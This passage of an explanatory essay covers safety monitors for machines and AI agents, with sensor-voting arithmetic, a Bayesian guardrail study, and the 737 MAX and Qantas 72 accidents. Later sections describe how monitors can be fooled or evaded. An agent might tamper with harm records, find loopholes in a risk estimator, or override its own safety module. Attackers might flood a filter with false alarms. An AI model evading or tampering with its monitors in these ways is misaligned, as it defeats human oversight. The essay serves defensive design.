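or about 0.03%. The formula is the same for false alarms and misses, so a two-out-of-three vote reduces both. Other voting rules reduce one at the expense of the other.

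| Rule | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Act if any of three detects danger | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Act if at least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Act only if all three do | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, only 0.98% of one such sensor's alarms are real, which is slightly too few even for blocking. With the two-out-of-three vote, 25% are real, which is just enough for a rescue.

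These figures no longer hold if the sensors share a fault. Ice may cover all three at once, or all three may contain parts from the same bad batch. Suppose one error in ten affects all three sensors at once. The voted error rate is then about 0.12% instead of 0.03%, and only 7% of the alarms are real, so the rescue is no longer justified. Adding more sensors barely helps, because the shared fault alone causes errors 0.1% of the time. If every error is shared, voting does not reduce the error rate at all.

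A shared error can even make a majority vote reject the best sensor. The Airbus A330 airliner has three vanes that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. One is on the left of the fuselage and two are close together on the right. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, both right-hand vanes may be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways through the air. The vote would then discard the left-hand vane even if it was the most accurate.

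Language-model monitors can fail together. Three classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss the same unfamiliar attack, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent classifiers.

### A guardrail that takes the cautious view

So far p has been a known number, but a module usually has to estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that allows for such errors. It considers many theories of the world, each with a probability based on the data so far, and rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much risk.

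They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the most worried member puts the risk at 5%, the true risk is at most 5%. But listening to every member, however implausible their theory, would mean forbidding almost everything.

The guardrail therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps the n-th theory τₙ if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α · Σₘ≤ₙ P(τₘ | D),

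where D is the data and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, a theory stays if it holds at least a share α of the total probability of itself and all the more probable ones. The guardrail then takes the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts and rejects the action if this exceeds a limit.

Here is an example with three theories about one proposed action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
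|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 3.45%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory, and the highest remaining risk is 3%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three, and the highest risk is 40%. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail allows the action at α = 0.1 but rejects it at α = 0.04.

A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. If the designer gave the true theory a probability P(τ*) before seeing any data, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ*). If the three theories started out equally likely, this minimum probability is 70% for α = 0.1 and 88% for α = 0.04. The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list.

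Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a single payout is too large. The arms that pay best are also the most dangerous, and each game lasts at most 25 pulls. Over 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely rejected anything, and the player often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little reward.

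Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk of death per pull, because a 10% risk repeated over 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of dying. Keeping the total risk near 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull. A limit on each action is therefore a poor guide to the total risk of a long task.

The guardrail calculates a bound on harm from the proposed action, but not from blocking it. If it rejects all ten arms, the game ends and the player loses only some reward. If it rejected every action for the car heading towards a wall, the car would coast into the wall. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, but they are concerned with how much it hampers the agent, not whether it hurts anyone.

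A designer could treat doing nothing as one more action and calculate a bound for it too. Near the wall, the guardrail would then reject coasting. It might also reject every other action, so it would need a rule for choosing the least bad one.

The cautious bound also suits blocking better than rescue. In the example, a module using the cautious bound of 40% would start a rescue because that exceeds the 23% threshold. But the average estimate is 3.45%, and at that probability the expected losses from a rescue far exceed the expected gains. A module that can start actions therefore needs estimates that are as pessimistic about its own intervention as about the danger.

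Any such estimate depends on accurate records of past harm. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the theory that harm is the actual event from the theory that harm is the record of it. An agent that learned the second theory could avoid "harm" by tampering with the recorder. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories, so it could treat the first attempt at tampering as harmful and reject it. A broken sensor also falsifies the record, and two airliner accidents show how a protective function can respond to false data.

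### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a *stall* (when the wing loses lift because its angle of attack is too high), these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots, which made it an initiating module, although Boeing added it to improve handling and not as a safety monitor.

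The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, identified three faults in the original design in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*:

- MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.
- When a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up and then released them, this reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
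- Each push moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of where it already was, so repeated pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column.

The second fault was that the pilots' correction prompted the software to start again, even though the correction was good evidence that MCAS was wrong.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. A stall warning shook the captain's control column as the aircraft left the ground. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. It did this 21 times over about five minutes, and each time the crew used the trim switches to raise it again. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

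The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The table gives the stabilizer's position in the final minute, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. The captain had kept the aircraft under control while the position stayed above about 5.

| Seconds after the handover | Length of the automatic nose-down push | Stabilizer setting reached | First officer's nose-up trim in response |
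|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.4 | – |
| 6 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s |
| 21 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s |
| 33 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s |
| 49 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots did have an override, which was to switch off the electric stabilizer trim. Another crew had stopped the same repeated pushes this way on the aircraft's previous flight, but their written report didn't mention the stall warning or the switches, so the next crew took off without that information. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing, following FAA guidance, had assumed pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, amid several other warnings and frequent instructions from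 air traffic control.

After the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* attributes the loss of control to the same weakness. One faulty sensor led to four nose-down movements, and the pilots couldn't recover from the last. According to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)*, the pilots couldn't correct the trim by hand. The preliminary investigation left open whether they didn't know how or the aircraft was going too fast for the manual control to work.

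The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020 and required changes to each part of the design.

| Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares both and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Could push again after each correction by the pilot | Pushes once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Had no limit on the total movement | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |

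The 21-degree difference between the two sensors on the Lion Air flight would have kept the revised MCAS from acting. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can safely stay inactive either way, because tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules without it.

The cockpit was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On the original aircraft, this alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. It is now active on every 737 MAX.

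### Qantas Flight 72

The A330 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked, but a protective function still acted on bad data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false readings, or "spikes", labelled as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the nose down.

To avoid the problem with the two right-hand vanes, Airbus had programmed the computers to average the left-hand vane and one of the right-hand ones, and to use the third as a check. ATSB describes how two spikes from the left-hand unit got through:

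1. The first spike differed sharply from the median of the three readings. The computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value, about 2.3 degrees, for the next 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second. Only a longer error would have made the computers reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the current readings without comparing them with the median.
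4. A second spike was present at that moment. The computers averaged its 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 and got about 26 degrees.
5. Two protective functions responded to this apparent stall. One moved the *elevators*, the control surfaces at the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6, for a total of 10 degrees nose-down.

Airbus established these figures with a simulation that reproduced the recorded movements. If the angle of attack had really been 26 degrees, lowering the nose would have been the right response.

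Each flight computer also had two channels that checked each other's calculations. This guards well against a faulty processor but not against a false reading that both channels receive. The channels detected a discrepancy because they sampled the readings at slightly different times, but by then the nose was already going down.

The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. It had no effect for about 1.8 seconds, and then the aircraft responded normally. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before climbing back. Less than three minutes later it dived again, and the pilots had no control over the pitch for about 2.8 seconds. The second dive was gentler because the first fault had disabled some of the computers' functions and the 4-degree protection switched off during the dive.

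The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew members, and 12 of the injuries were serious.

The outcome could easily have been worse if the functions had been able to act under any flight conditions. Below 500 feet, the first function responds only after the measured angle of attack has been high for at least two seconds, and the computers would reject a unit before a spike lasted that long. The second function works only at high speed with the wheels and flaps retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

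| | 737 MAX with the original MCAS | A330 on Flight 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Three, with a gap in the comparison |
| Could pilots override it? | Yes, but MCAS started again unless they switched off the electric trim | Not for about two or three seconds, then fully |
| Limit on its authority | None on the total movement | At most 10 degrees of elevator, with tighter conditions near the ground |
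| Result | 346 deaths in two accidents | At least 119 injuries |

The comparison is a reason not to treat a pilot's ability to override the system as a sufficient safeguard. The Lion Air pilots could override it throughout and still died. The Qantas pilots briefly could not, but they landed safely because the intervention was short and limited and happened at a great height.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw changed an A330 or A340's path. The design reviews, safety analysis and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw, and ordinary testing was very unlikely to find it by chance. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one of the three units can't affect it. Two units with the same error could still outvote a correct one, but Airbus had considered that case from the start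 and judged it extremely improbable.

### Setting off a module on purpose

Faulty sensors produce false alarms at random, but an attacker who can influence a monitor's inputs may be able to trigger them when they would do the most damage. An attacker could plant alarming text in a document that an AI agent has to process, so that a filter blocks the agent's legitimate work. An attacker could also set off a shutdown module by imitating a stop order or interrupting the heartbeat signal that keeps the machine running.

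The damage from a false trigger depends on what the module can do. If a filter triggers falsely, the user usually just has to retry, but a shutdown module can stop a whole fleet of vehicles, or a hospital's software in the middle of an operation. If a module can call the police, an attacker could also use it to send them after an innocent person.

False triggers can also wear down the people who respond to them. The detector in the earlier example produced about 5,095 alarms per million actions, of which 95 were real. If an attacker adds 5,000 false alarms, the share of real ones falls from 1.9% to 0.9%, which is below the threshold for blocking. The operators may then reasonably relax the filter or switch it off, which may have been the attacker's aim. Where people review each alarm, the extra alarms also delay the review of real ones.

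Making a module harder to trigger usually makes it slower or less reliable in an emergency. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine has no time to enter a password. Designers can let anybody nearby press the red button on the machine, since few attackers will be standing there, and require proof of the sender for remote stop orders. This doesn't work for a module that stops the machine when a heartbeat signal is lost, because a missing signal can't be authenticated. A car that stops when it loses contact will also stop when somebody jams its radio. Letting the car drive on without supervision may be worse, so the remedy is to make the stop as harmless as possible.

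An attacker may also want the monitor to stay silent during real harm. Bengio and colleagues say the agent itself might learn to find loopholes in the program that estimates risk. Lowering the alarm threshold makes such loopholes harder to find but false alarms easier to trigger, so designers can't eliminate both problems by adjusting the threshold alone.

### Limits on a module's authority

Designers can't prevent every false alarm, so they limit what a module can do when it is wrong. The simplest limit is a short list of permitted actions, each with a maximum size and number of repetitions. The revised MCAS has one action, which it may take once per event and only up to a fixed point. A single limited action like this, or like the F-16's fixed recovery manoeuvre, is much easier to test than a free choice of actions.

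A second limit is to try reversible actions first. Suppose a block costs 1 if it is a mistake and avoids 40 of the 100 units of harm, while a rescue costs 30 and avoids all 100. Comparing the average gains gives three ranges:

| Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Do nothing |
| 2.4% to 33% | Block |
| Above 33% | Rescue |

If the rescue were the only option, it would be worthwhile above 23%. When a block with smaller drawbacks is also available, the module should wait until 33%, because the rescue's added benefit over the block must outweigh its added drawbacks. A reversible first step, such as holding a suspicious payment, can allow time for a better estimate, but only if the harm can wait. A module that gives a gentle warning before braking may use up the distance it needs to stop.

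Most designers also let a human override the module. The 737 MAX accidents suggest that operators must know the module exists and recognise when it is acting. They also suggest that the override must work at the speeds and forces of a real emergency and stay in effect until someone deliberately cancels it. The FAA now goes further for the 737 MAX's stabilizer. It requires that safe flight after any foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, so an override can't be the only protection.

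A person should hold the override, through a channel the AI agent can't use. If the agent could cancel the interventions of its own safety module, the module would protect only against honest mistakes. Some modules need a weaker override or none, because the person may be the one in trouble, like the F-16 pilot who lost consciousness.

Finally, the module should have sensors of its own, so that one fault can't corrupt the inputs to both the policy and the monitor. These work best if they differ from the policy's sensors in type and position. Designers also have to specify what happens when the sensors disagree. MCAS can safely stay inactive in that case, so two sensors are enough. A ventilator's backup needs a third reading to identify which of the other two is wrong, because the patient may need the backup at that moment.
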